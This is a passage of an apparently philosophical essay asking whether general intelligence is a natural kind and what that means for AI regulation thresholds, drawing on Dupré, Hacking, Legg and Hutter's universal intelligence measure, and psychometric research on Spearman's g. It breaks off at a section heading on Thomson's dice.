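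Suppose a language model proves new theorems but cannot count the overlapping circles in a simple drawing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have this sort of profile, superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others. The failure does not rule out general intelligence. The mathematician Leonhard Euler could not have counted the circles either after he went blind, and he went on producing mathematics for years. But people knew why Euler would fail, so they could tell which other tasks he would fail for the same reason. Whether the inspector can explain the model's failures therefore matters more to her than how many there are. If nobody knows why the model fails, she cannot tell whether the fault is confined to drawings or will also turn up when the model plans a route.

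### Clusters made by the market

AI scores can rise together because developers work on many skills at once, often for commercial reasons. Customers pay for programming, mathematics and clear writing, and a company with a larger budget can improve all three.

Boyd could not rule out the market merely because it lies outside the machine. Khalidi discusses doctors, who resemble one another because they follow a common curriculum, use similar instruments, and have learned what their patients need them to know. These are real causes, and "doctor" may well be a real kind. Khalidi contrasts doctors with widgets that a factory makes on a billionaire's whim. The widgets are virtually identical, but only because the blueprint lists their properties. Nothing connects those properties to one another and they have no further effects, so the widgets are not a natural kind.

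An AI model could resemble either. If its developer trained it separately for each benchmark on a list, it would be much like a widget, and calling it generally intelligent would add nothing to the list. It would be more like a doctor if training for some abilities regularly produced others that the developer hadn't trained for. A developer could investigate this by removing mathematics from a model's training and checking whether its programming got worse.

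So a cluster of abilities that the market holds together can count as a kind, though perhaps a kind of product rather than a kind of mind. It would let us predict, for example, that a model good at programming and mathematics is probably good at other things customers want. But the inspector is worried about dangerous abilities, which customers may not want and developers may try to suppress, so the market gives her no reason to expect those abilities to follow the same pattern. Even the commercial pattern could disappear within a year if companies began to specialise.

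### Strong but breakable correlations

On the cluster-kind account, abilities should correlate strongly but be separable. We should expect exceptions like Molaison and the savants, and these should occur when, and only when, something has interfered with the mechanism. A researcher who explained every exception by inventing another interference would make the account untestable.

A mechanism that keeps abilities together should help them survive some disturbance. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster in humans and could be one in machines. He criticises AGI evaluations that test a model only once, because they cannot distinguish a durable ability from one that collapses under delay or stress. He also objects to giving every ability the same weight, which conflicts with what research on human intelligence suggests.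 If planning supports many other abilities and mental arithmetic supports few, the inspector has a reason, independent of her own preferences, to give planning more weight.

The weights might not carry over from people to machines, because a different mechanism should produce a different cluster. In people, abilities may go together because they draw on the same memory or were taught together at school. In machines, they might instead group by whether a computer can check the answers automatically, since checkable tasks are easier to train on. A good test of human abilities could then sample a machine's abilities badly. If machines with very different training all showed the human pattern anyway, that would support the essentialist. If the pattern changed with every new training method, the inspector would have to work out the cluster again for each generation of models.

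## The conventional account: boundaries and weights set by purpose

On the conventional account, the inspector's rule gives her no way to weigh planning against mathematics because there are no correct weights to find. Some groupings of abilities are still better than others, so the crudest version of this account, which treats them all as equally good, is false. Grouping abilities by first letter, for example, would put archery with algebra and astronomy. Nobody would expect a good archer to be good at algebra, so the grouping would be useless to a teacher, an employer or an inspector. Philosophers who favour a conventional account usually hold a more modest version. Some think the world contains many real groupings and our purposes select among them. Others think a person is intelligent only relative to the problems that somebody considers worth solving.

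### Carpenters and botanists

The philosopher John Dupré calls his view "promiscuous realism". *Disorder* (Dupré 2025) returns to one of his examples, cedar. For a carpenter, cedar is a wood that resists rot and repels moths. In Europe it generally comes from trees of the genus *Cedrus*. Americans line chests with Eastern red cedar, a juniper, and build outdoors with Western red cedar, a cypress. A botanist puts these trees in three genera, but the carpenter is not mistaken to group them together, because his category helps him predict how well a plank will last in the rain. The botanist's genera are useful for predicting other things.

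Dupré's view is a form of realism because whether a plank rots doesn't depend on what the carpenter wants. *Promiscuous Realism*, a critical discussion by Robert Wilson, quotes Dupré's claim that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world". Scientists are as free as carpenters to choose among them. According to Dupré, biologists use more than two dozen definitions of species, some based on ancestry and others on ecology, physiology or genetics, and no single definition suits all their work.

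Wilson thought that biologists might still converge on one account of species. Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism: Reply to Wilson*, admits that he cannot rule this out but considers it unlikely, because evolution is itself a mixture of different processes and so gives us no reason to expect one privileged set of categories. Promiscuous realism about species therefore rests partly on a prediction about how the science will turn out. Chemists did converge on classifying elements by atomic number. Anyone who extends Dupré's view to intelligence needs some reason to think that abilities are more like organisms than like elements. One reason is that abilities have varied origins. People's abilities come from evolution, schooling and culture, while machines' abilities come from training data and engineers' decisions.

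If the extension is right, an employer can group the abilities that make a good accountant, and a regulator can group those that would help a system attack a power grid. Both groupings would be real, and there would be no more reason to call one "general intelligence" than the other.

### Clever in Usenge

Another version of the conventional account starts from how people use the word. Curry (2021) argues in *Street Smarts* that to call someone intelligent in everyday speech is to say that they are better than most at solving intellectual problems the speaker considers worth solving. People disagree widely about which problems are worth solving. The Chewa of Zambia treat obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. The Luo of Kenya have four words for intelligence, which cover knowledge, respect, practical skill and initiative.

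Curry's main case is a study by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, a Kenyan village where almost all the children had parasitic illnesses. The children treated themselves and others with herbal medicines. Sternberg and Grigorenko tested the children's knowledge of these remedies and gave them conventional intelligence tests. Knowledge of the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning and correlated negatively with vocabulary in English, the language they used at school. Many families placed little value on formal schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices. An American teacher might therefore consider a child slow while the child's uncle considers her clever, and Curry holds that neither is wrong.

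There are still facts about what a person can do. The child either knows which plant to use or she doesn't. Curry uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "real patterns" for abilities like hers, which exist whether or not anyone notices them. But they count as intelligence only relative to somebody's idea of an intelligent person.

Curry analyzes the everyday concept of intelligence and leaves open whether g measures something in the brain. An essentialist could accept everything he says about Usenge and still look for a scientific kind behind the tests, just as zoologists could classify whales as mammals while sailors still called them fish. The everyday concept is also unsuitable for safety rules because it compares people with their peers. A dangerous model does not become safer when its competitors improve, so the inspector needs a fixed standard.

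### Hacking's doubts about natural kinds

In *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (2007), Ian Hacking argues that the phrase "natural kind" has outlived its usefulness. He accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that there is any useful class of natural kinds. He sees nothing important that philosophers' standard examples, including tigers, water, heat and multiple sclerosis, all share. Kevlar is an artificial material that a company patented, yet police officers, canoeists and materials scientists all have good reasons to care about what it is. In his view, philosophers tend to call whichever classes they most admire "natural kinds".

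Hacking proposes taking any discussion that improves our understanding of nature, deleting every mention of natural kinds, and seeing whether it becomes clearer. After the deletion, the inspector would still need to know whether a model's results on the abilities she tested are evidence about the abilities she didn't test. So Hacking's doubts do little to support the conventional account of intelligence in particular. They apply to gold as well, and nobody concludes from them that its melting point is a matter of choice. They are better taken as advice about method. *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* develops this advice by proposing to study kinds without first choosing between rival theories of what makes a kind natural.

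Hacking also remarks that predictions from past cases work best with artefacts, because we build them to do reliably what we want. This is less true of language models than of kettles, since developers train the models on large bodies of text and do not specify each ability in advance.

### Many goals, many environments

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale of intelligence is at most a convention. They criticize the scale on which, as they summarize it, frogs are smarter than nematodes, cats are smarter than frogs, and apes and then humans rank higher still. People who expect AI to surpass humans usually have a scale like this in mind.

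Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Their next premise is that there are a great many of both, and that success with one need not bring success with another. For example, a self-driving car shown a chessboard could not make a legal move, and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

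They then claim that there is no privileged way to sort these goals and environments into types. The choice of types changes the result even if every type counts equally. The inspector's model scored 95 for mathematics and 40 for planning, an average of 67.5. If the drafter splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and the model scores 95 on both, the average rises to 76.7. If the drafter instead splits planning into routes and timetables, and the model scores 40 on both, the average falls to 58.3, below the human level of 60.

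The last premise is that there is no privileged way to weight the types either. Imagine a second model that is worse at mathematics and better at planning:

| | Mathematics | Planning | Average with equal weights | Average if planning counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 58.3 |
| Second model | 60 | 70 | 65.0 | 66.7 |

The first model ranks higher if mathematics has more than about 46 per cent of the weight, and otherwise the second does. The inspector could not learn which side of 46 per cent is correct by examining the models more closely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, and that any way of reducing them to one scale or fixing a threshold would be arbitrary.

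The choice of weights can change how two systems rank only when each is better than the other at something. A third model that scored 50 for mathematics and 30 for planning would rank below both of the others under any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

Weights that are arbitrary in general can still be well justified for a particular purpose. If a rule exists to stop AI systems from carrying out long cyberattacks, its drafter has good reason to count planning heavily. This is compatible with the argument, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as always relative to the goals and environments of interest. But the drafter's justification would come from what she knows about cyberattacks, so the rule would work just as well without the words "general intelligence".

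### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider had already described systems that do not fit on the ladder. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she contrasts AGI with savant systems, which surpass humans in at least one respect but fall well short of ordinary adults in others. She counts chatbots among them. A strict definition of AGI requires a system to be indistinguishable from a normal human at ordinary cognitive tasks, so developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things before they could qualify. Schneider warns that people who expect humanlike AI to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

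A threshold that applies only when a system matches people at everything might never apply to a savant system, however dangerous its best ability became. Averaging the scores would not reliably solve this, because a low score for planning could offset a very high one for designing viruses.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people object to the stereotypes attached to the word "savant". Its opposite is "familiar intelligence", which a system has to the degree that it thinks as we do. A system can be familiar in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI stranger than either, since it has no body to feed and shares no evolutionary history with us.

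They argue from the example of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features that are in the images but that people cannot see. This counts against critics who took the mistakes as proof that classifiers had never understood the pictures. The mistakes resemble those people make about optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would be strong evidence against general intelligence only if all abilities lay on one scale, so that failing an easy task implied failing the harder ones.

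Their warning about IQ tests rests on the same reasoning. One high score is no better as evidence that a machine has broad ability than one absurd mistake is as evidence that it doesn't. The warning is sound for a single test, but a large and varied set of tests could still be informative. Isolated failures can also matter in practice. If a model that controls a crane sometimes fails to detect a person, the site manager should worry even if the failure isn't evidence about the model's general intelligence.

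### Can mathematics choose the weights?

If people's choices are the problem, perhaps a formula could replace them. The best-known attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who also define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They include every environment that a computer could simulate, so nobody has to draw up a list, and let a mathematical rule set the weights:

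Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

The agent, π, is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment, μ, sends the agent observations and rewards. It could be a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and earns a reward for each correct guess. V(π, μ), which never exceeds 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts eight times as much as one that needs 13. The weighted sum, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

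The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter think a crude program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher.

They give simple environments more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An agent that expects 10 will do better on average if simple patterns carry more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The inspector also has a practical reason to be wary of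 it. Simulating the task of persuading an official to hand over a password would take a very long program, so the task would have almost no weight in the total.

Even someone who accepts the preference for simplicity has to decide what counts as simple, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer with its own programming language. Changing the machine changes the complexity of any environment by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This difference is negligible for many purposes, but the weights halve with each bit, so 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change which of two agents ranked as more intelligent.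 They hoped the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. They examine AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Suppose that AIXI's first action is to press the left of two buttons, in an environment where pressing left brings no reward ever again and pressing right brings the maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and some reference machine gives it 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that presses right first scores at least 0.999. By a similar method, Leike and Hutter find a machine on which an agent that does nothing gets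 almost the highest possible score. They call this measure of intelligence "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines whose language translates easily into that of some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the finding that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

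Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes anything else. The third model in the earlier example ranked below the others under any weights only because the list contained just two abilities. If the list included every computable environment, no model would rank below another under all weights.

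This result is weaker in practice than it seems, because AI systems work on Earth and not in every environment a computer could simulate. Few places on Earth reward a single button press for ever. We could weight environments by how often systems meet them, but a hospital and a navy meet different ones, so the weights would again depend on whose work we had in mind. The inspector could not calculate Υ in any case. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value, which makes it hard to build a practical test.

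### When the choice of tests hardly matters

A better reply to the conventional account is that the choice of tests and weights may be arbitrary but unimportant. If people who do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, any reasonable set of tests will rank people in much the same order.

Suppose that two psychologists each choose m tests, with no test in common. Every test has the same spread of scores, and any two of the tests have the same correlation, r, whoever chose them. Each psychologist adds up a person's scores to get a total. With the variance of each test set to 1, the variance of either total is m + m(m − 1)r. The covariance of the two totals is m²r, because each of the m tests on one side has a covariance of r with each of the m tests on the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

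correlation between totals = rm ÷ (1 − r + rm)

With eight tests each and r = 0.7, the totals correlate at about 0.95, so the psychologists may disagree completely about what belongs in an intelligence test and still rank people almost identically. With r = 0.2, the correlation drops to about 0.67, and the choice of tests matters a good deal. Each psychologist would then need 76 tests to reach 0.95.

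This limits what Chilson and Schwitzgebel can conclude. They acknowledge that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Where the correlations are strong, the drafter's arbitrary choices do little harm, and researchers can measure whether AI benchmark scores correlate strongly.

But a correlation can change with the population it is measured in. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation nearly vanishes. A sample of AI models ranging from small, old ones to large, new ones could produce high correlations in the same way, and the inspector might learn little from them about the differences between this year's best models.

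The formula also gives no information about a different kind of test-taker. Suppose that reading and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.7 among people, and that someone gives both tests to a pocket calculator. It comes first in arithmetic and last in reading, and the correlation among people is unchanged. No one could have predicted the calculator's reading score from the human data. For the same reason, the inspector cannot conclude from human data that her choice of tests is unimportant for a new kind of machine. She would need data from similar machines, and she would still have to assume that the tests she left out correlate with the rest as strongly as the tests she chose.

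High correlations are also less reassuring for a pass mark than for a ranking. If two sets of tests correlate at 0.95, scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is the average, roughly one system in ten will pass one set and fail the other. At a correlation of 0.67, more than one in four will. Even if every set of tests ranked all systems the same way, someone would still have to decide how high in the ranking safeguards should begin.

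## The general factor in human test scores

Whether the choice of tests matters depends on how closely abilities correlate, which psychologists have been measuring in people since 1904. That year, Spearman's *General Intelligence* reported experiments on 123 people, mostly pupils at a Berkshire village school and boys at a preparatory school for Harrow. He measured the smallest difference in pitch they could hear, and tested how well some of them could distinguish shades of grey and weights. He then compared the children's results with their examination marks and with other people's opinions of how clever and sensible they were.

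The table gives the correlations he found at the preparatory school. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
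| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. They also almost always get smaller along each row and down each column. Even music, which people usually thought of as a separate talent, correlated more strongly with classics than with an ear for pitch. Spearman concluded that correlations between dissimilar activities were wholly due to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and psychologists still disagree about whether there is one such function or a group of them.

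Some of his evidence was weaker than he thought. At the village school, measures of intelligence correlated with measures of sensory discrimination at only 0.38 on average. But unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly with anything, so Spearman corrected the figure for how poorly the measures of each sort agreed among themselves (0.55 for intelligence and 0.25 for discrimination):

0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.0

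He concluded from this that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to the correct value of 1.00. The method is sound, but its inputs were imprecise because he had tested only 24 children. If the 0.25 had been 0.35, the corrected correlation for the children would have dropped to 0.87.

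The only comparable figures Spearman knew of, from Columbia University, fitted his pattern poorly. He explained that students concentrate on the subjects they need and neglect the rest, so a university is the wrong place to look for natural correlations. That is plausible, but it means the pattern depends on who takes the tests and what they have been doing, as well as on how minds work.

### The one-factor model

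Spearman's idea leads to a simple model of test scores:

score = loading × g + specific part

Here g varies from person to person, and a test's loading is how strongly its scores are related to g. The specific part covers everything else that affects the score, including skills that only this test requires and luck on the day. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. Scores and g are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

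On that scale, the correlation between two tests is the average, over everyone tested, of one score multiplied by the other. If the loadings are a and b and the specific parts are s and t, the product is

(ag + s)(bg + t) = abg² + agt + bgs + st

The average of g² is 1, and the last three terms average zero because g, s and t are unrelated. This leaves ab, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

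Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, puzzles 0.6 and memory 0.5. The model then gives six correlations:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

The numbers fall along each row and down each column, as they nearly did at the preparatory school. They also obey a stricter rule. There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the same result:

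- vocabulary with arithmetic, puzzles with memory: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary with puzzles, arithmetic with memory: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary with memory, arithmetic with puzzles: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings once, so each equals 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168. In his later work, Spearman treated equal products as a sign of a single cause. In his early data, the products are fairly close to equal. For classics, French, English and music, they are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42, but for classics, English, mathematics and pitch, they are 0.35, 0.38 and 0.42. A single cause of this sort implies equal products, but other arrangements of causes can produce them too.

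Factor analysis runs the calculation backwards, from known correlations to unknown loadings. In the example, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of vocabulary's loading of 0.8. Real correlations never fit perfectly, so a computer finds the loadings whose products come closest to them, and a researcher checks how large the remaining errors are.

### How much g accounts for

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, an average of 43.5 per cent. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, put the usual figure between 25 and 50 per cent, a result that hundreds of studies have replicated.

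Some researchers report higher figures because they use principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, called the first principal component, without separating out what is specific to each test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 per cent as the typical range for people under this method. In the four-test example, principal component analysis gives 57 per cent instead of 43.5, and it would give 25 per cent even if the four tests were uncorrelated. De la Fuente and colleagues applied both methods to seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The general factor accounted for 26.5 per cent of the variance and the first principal component for 35.8 per cent.

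These shares limit how well anyone can predict an individual's scores. Suppose a psychologist knew a man's g exactly and wanted to guess his score on a new test, scaled like an IQ test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If g accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in scores, knowing it would reduce the typical error of her guess from 15 points to about 11.6. So g makes human abilities only moderately projectible.

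### Carroll's hierarchy

If two tests share something besides g, the products stop being equal. Suppose one good teacher taught some of the children both vocabulary and arithmetic, which raised the correlation between the two from 0.56 to 0.70. One product would rise to 0.21 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and a single factor would no longer explain all the correlations.

Spearman found a case of this himself. What two Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74 per cent with what two French exercises had in common. The other 26 per cent was specific to each language. He thought only very similar activities shared a specific element like this, but later psychologists found such elements across wide areas such as memory and spatial ability.

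In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model combines this hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which depends on what a person has learned. Horn rejected the top level and considered the general factor a mixture of distinct abilities.

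Which ability appears closest to g depends on whether researchers compare broad abilities or individual tests. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) point out in *More than "just 1 g"?* that among broad abilities, fluid reasoning is often statistically indistinguishable from g. Among individual tests, however, those of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, tend to have the highest loadings on g. This complicates the view that g is raw reasoning power, since recalling a word's meaning takes hardly any reasoning. One explanation is that people who reason well learn more words over the years, but Sarraf and colleagues consider the direct evidence for this weak.

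### Different batteries, the same g

If each set of tests produced its own general factor, g would be an artefact of test design. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 436 adults from a study of twins who had grown up apart, including the twins' spouses and other relatives. The participants took three batteries designed by different psychologists, with 42 tests in all. Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each battery, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

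Earlier studies had found similar agreement by applying different methods of factor analysis to the same tests. Johnson and colleagues explain that this proves little, because when many scores all correlate positively, any two positively weighted totals of them will agree closely. Comparing different batteries of tests avoids this problem.

The batteries could have been more independent. All three included vocabulary and arithmetic, and two included memory for strings of digits. Johnson and colleagues also left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not think it directly relevant to cognitive ability. To save time, they did not give the batteries' tests of social perception and auditory ability. The result is good evidence that psychologists who share a rough idea of mental ability will find the same g, but weaker evidence about what psychologists with a very different idea of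 it would find.

Two batteries whose factors correlate at 0.99 can still rank people somewhat differently. The factors exclude whatever is specific to each test, but a person's actual score includes it. If each battery had 14 tests, and all the tests correlated with one another at 0.30, people's total scores on the two batteries would correlate at only about 0.86.

### School and work

*Intelligence and educational achievement*, a study of more than 70,000 English children by Deary, Strand and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor in examination results at 16. Intelligence accounted for 58.6 per cent of the variance in mathematics results, 48 per cent in English and 18.1 per cent in art and design.

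This relationship is strong, but school success is not a fully independent check on intelligence tests. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, describes how Alfred Binet, who developed the first IQ test, wanted its scores to agree with an outside standard such as teachers' assessments. Akbay argues that psychologists went on to define, measure and validate intelligence circularly, with no benchmark independent of the tests. Still, a test taken at age 11 could have failed to predict examination results five years later.

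General cognitive ability is less strongly related to performance at work than at school. For years psychologists cited a 1998 review that put its correlation with job performance at 0.51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and puts the correlation at 0.16, or 0.22 after statistical corrections. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in job performance.

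One of the corrections is for range restriction. Employers tend to hire people with high scores, and score differences within that group predict less. Researchers therefore estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found that some older figures were too high because researchers had assumed that applicants varied as much as the whole national population.

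The low figures may also arise because researchers often measure job performance by asking supervisors. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army project in which mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with soldiering proficiency. Both figures include a correction for range restriction. Test scores may therefore predict how well people can do a job much better than they predict how supervisors and peers rate them.

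### A summary or a cause

Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistic, from "psychological g", a real ability in each person. The evidence for psychometric g is about as strong as any in psychology, but it doesn't settle whether psychological g exists.

The fact that g predicts examination results does not show that it is a single underlying ability. If g were just a convenient total of several separate abilities, it would still predict those results, since examinations call on several abilities too. Similarly, a credit score predicts fairly well whether someone will repay a loan, even though it only summarizes past debts and payments and does not cause the repayment.

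Genetic studies come closer to testing the causal claim. De la Fuente and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with higher scores on one UK Biobank test tended to be associated with higher scores on the others, with an average genetic correlation of 0.53 across the seven tests. A single genetic factor accounted for 58.4 per cent of the genetic variance, though the share ranged from 9 per cent for reaction time to 95 per cent for a test in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order.

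De la Fuente and colleagues then looked at individual stretches of DNA. If a variant affects scores only through g, its effect on each test should be proportional to that test's loading. They found 30 stretches associated with the genetic factor, and only three departed significantly from this pattern. One of the three contains a variant in the gene APOE, a known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The variant's effects followed the loadings on every test except verbal and numerical reasoning, where it had almost no effect. Scores on that test differ little with age in this sample, so the variant probably affects how the mind ages rather than g itself.

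The 27 stretches that passed the test are the best evidence here for a causal g, but each has a tiny effect, so small departures from the proportions would be hard to detect. Two abilities can also be genetically correlated even if no gene affects both. For example, if good readers tend to have children with people who are good at mathematics, the children will tend to inherit variants for both abilities.

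More recent work makes the genetic factor look less dominant. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, added five tests of reading and language to the seven from UK Biobank. A single factor accounted for 46.8 per cent of the genetic variance in the twelve tests, and the rest was specific to individual tests. The average genetic correlation was 0.84 among the language tests, 0.59 among the others, and 0.32 between the two groups. This looks more like two linked clusters than one factor. However, children and young adults took the language tests while people over 40 took the others, which may partly explain the lower correlation between the two groups of tests.

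When Procopio and colleagues removed the general factor, the average genetic correlation between tests fell from 0.45 to −0.07. This drop would occur whether or not g causes the tests to correlate, because the analysis fits the factor to account for as much as possible of what the tests share.

The genes don't point to one biological process either. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture*, a study from November 2025, links variants associated with general ability to neurotransmitter metabolism, nervous system development, and the regulation of metabolism and immunity. A causal g could still exist as something that all these processes affect, much as many genes affect height, but the essentialist would have to say what that something is.

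### Differences between people and the mind of one person

Even if g is a cause, it might not be part of anyone's mind. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that quantities like g, which researchers infer from scores and do not observe directly, can be causes. But they argue that when the data consist of differences between people, the causal claim is about those differences and does not apply to the individual.

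Suppose the human mind consisted of twenty separate mechanisms with nothing in common, and some children grew up drinking water with lead in it, which damaged all twenty. Children who had drunk more lead would do worse on every test. Factor analysis would produce a strong general factor with a common cause, the lead. Yet no child would have a general ability, and a psychologist who studied how one of them solved a puzzle would find only the separate mechanisms.

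The pattern within one person can also differ from the pattern across a population. If a psychologist tested one woman every day for a year, her reasoning and memory might rise and fall with her sleep while her vocabulary stayed the same. Her scores would then show no link between vocabulary and reasoning, although the two correlate well across people. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a model must include the processes within individuals to support causal claims about them.

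Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause must operate within individuals. If g explains why Ann outscored Ben, then changing Ann's g should change Ann's score. Borsboom's 2015 reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind causal models of this kind. The objection is reasonable, and it makes the causal claim harder to establish, because we can't tell from a single round of tests what would happen if Ann's g changed.

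### What a human factor leaves out

A factor that describes differences between people also doesn't measure what they all share. If a million people had exactly the same g, their scores would differ only in the parts specific to each test. The correlations between tests would then vanish, and factor analysis would find no general factor, even if everyone in the group could reason well.

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa overlooked this when he proposed that g is a mechanism that all humans have and that evolved to deal with unfamiliar problems. Borsboom and Dolan (2006) replied in *Why g is not an adaptation* that the evidence for g is evidence for a source of individual differences, not for a mechanism common to the whole species, which is purely hypothetical. Kanazawa answered that all humans walk on two legs yet differ in how fast they run, so differences in g could likewise measure a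 universal adaptation. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues rejected this answer in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated*. The running analogy fails because nobody could discover from a list of sprinting times that humans have two legs, and a horse's faster time would not mean that it was better at walking on two legs.

The same mistake is easy to make with a machine. Suppose a machine takes the four tests in the earlier example and scores 3 standard deviations above the human average in vocabulary and arithmetic, and 3 below it in puzzles and memory. The standard formula for estimating g from these loadings gives about 1.3 standard deviations above average. A psychologist would expect a person with that estimate to score about 0.9 standard deviations above average on a fifth test with a loading of 0.7, but she has no good reason to expect the same of the machine.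 Almost no person has a profile like the machine's, which is a sign that the human model does not fit it.

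## How the same correlations arise without a single cause

Test scores can all correlate with one another even if no general ability exists. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson demonstrated this with dice, and psychologists have since proposed other ways it could happen. If one cause lies behind the scores, as Spearman thought, that favours the essentialist account. The rival explanations favour the other accounts, although they predict much the same scores as a single cause would.

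### Thomson's dice

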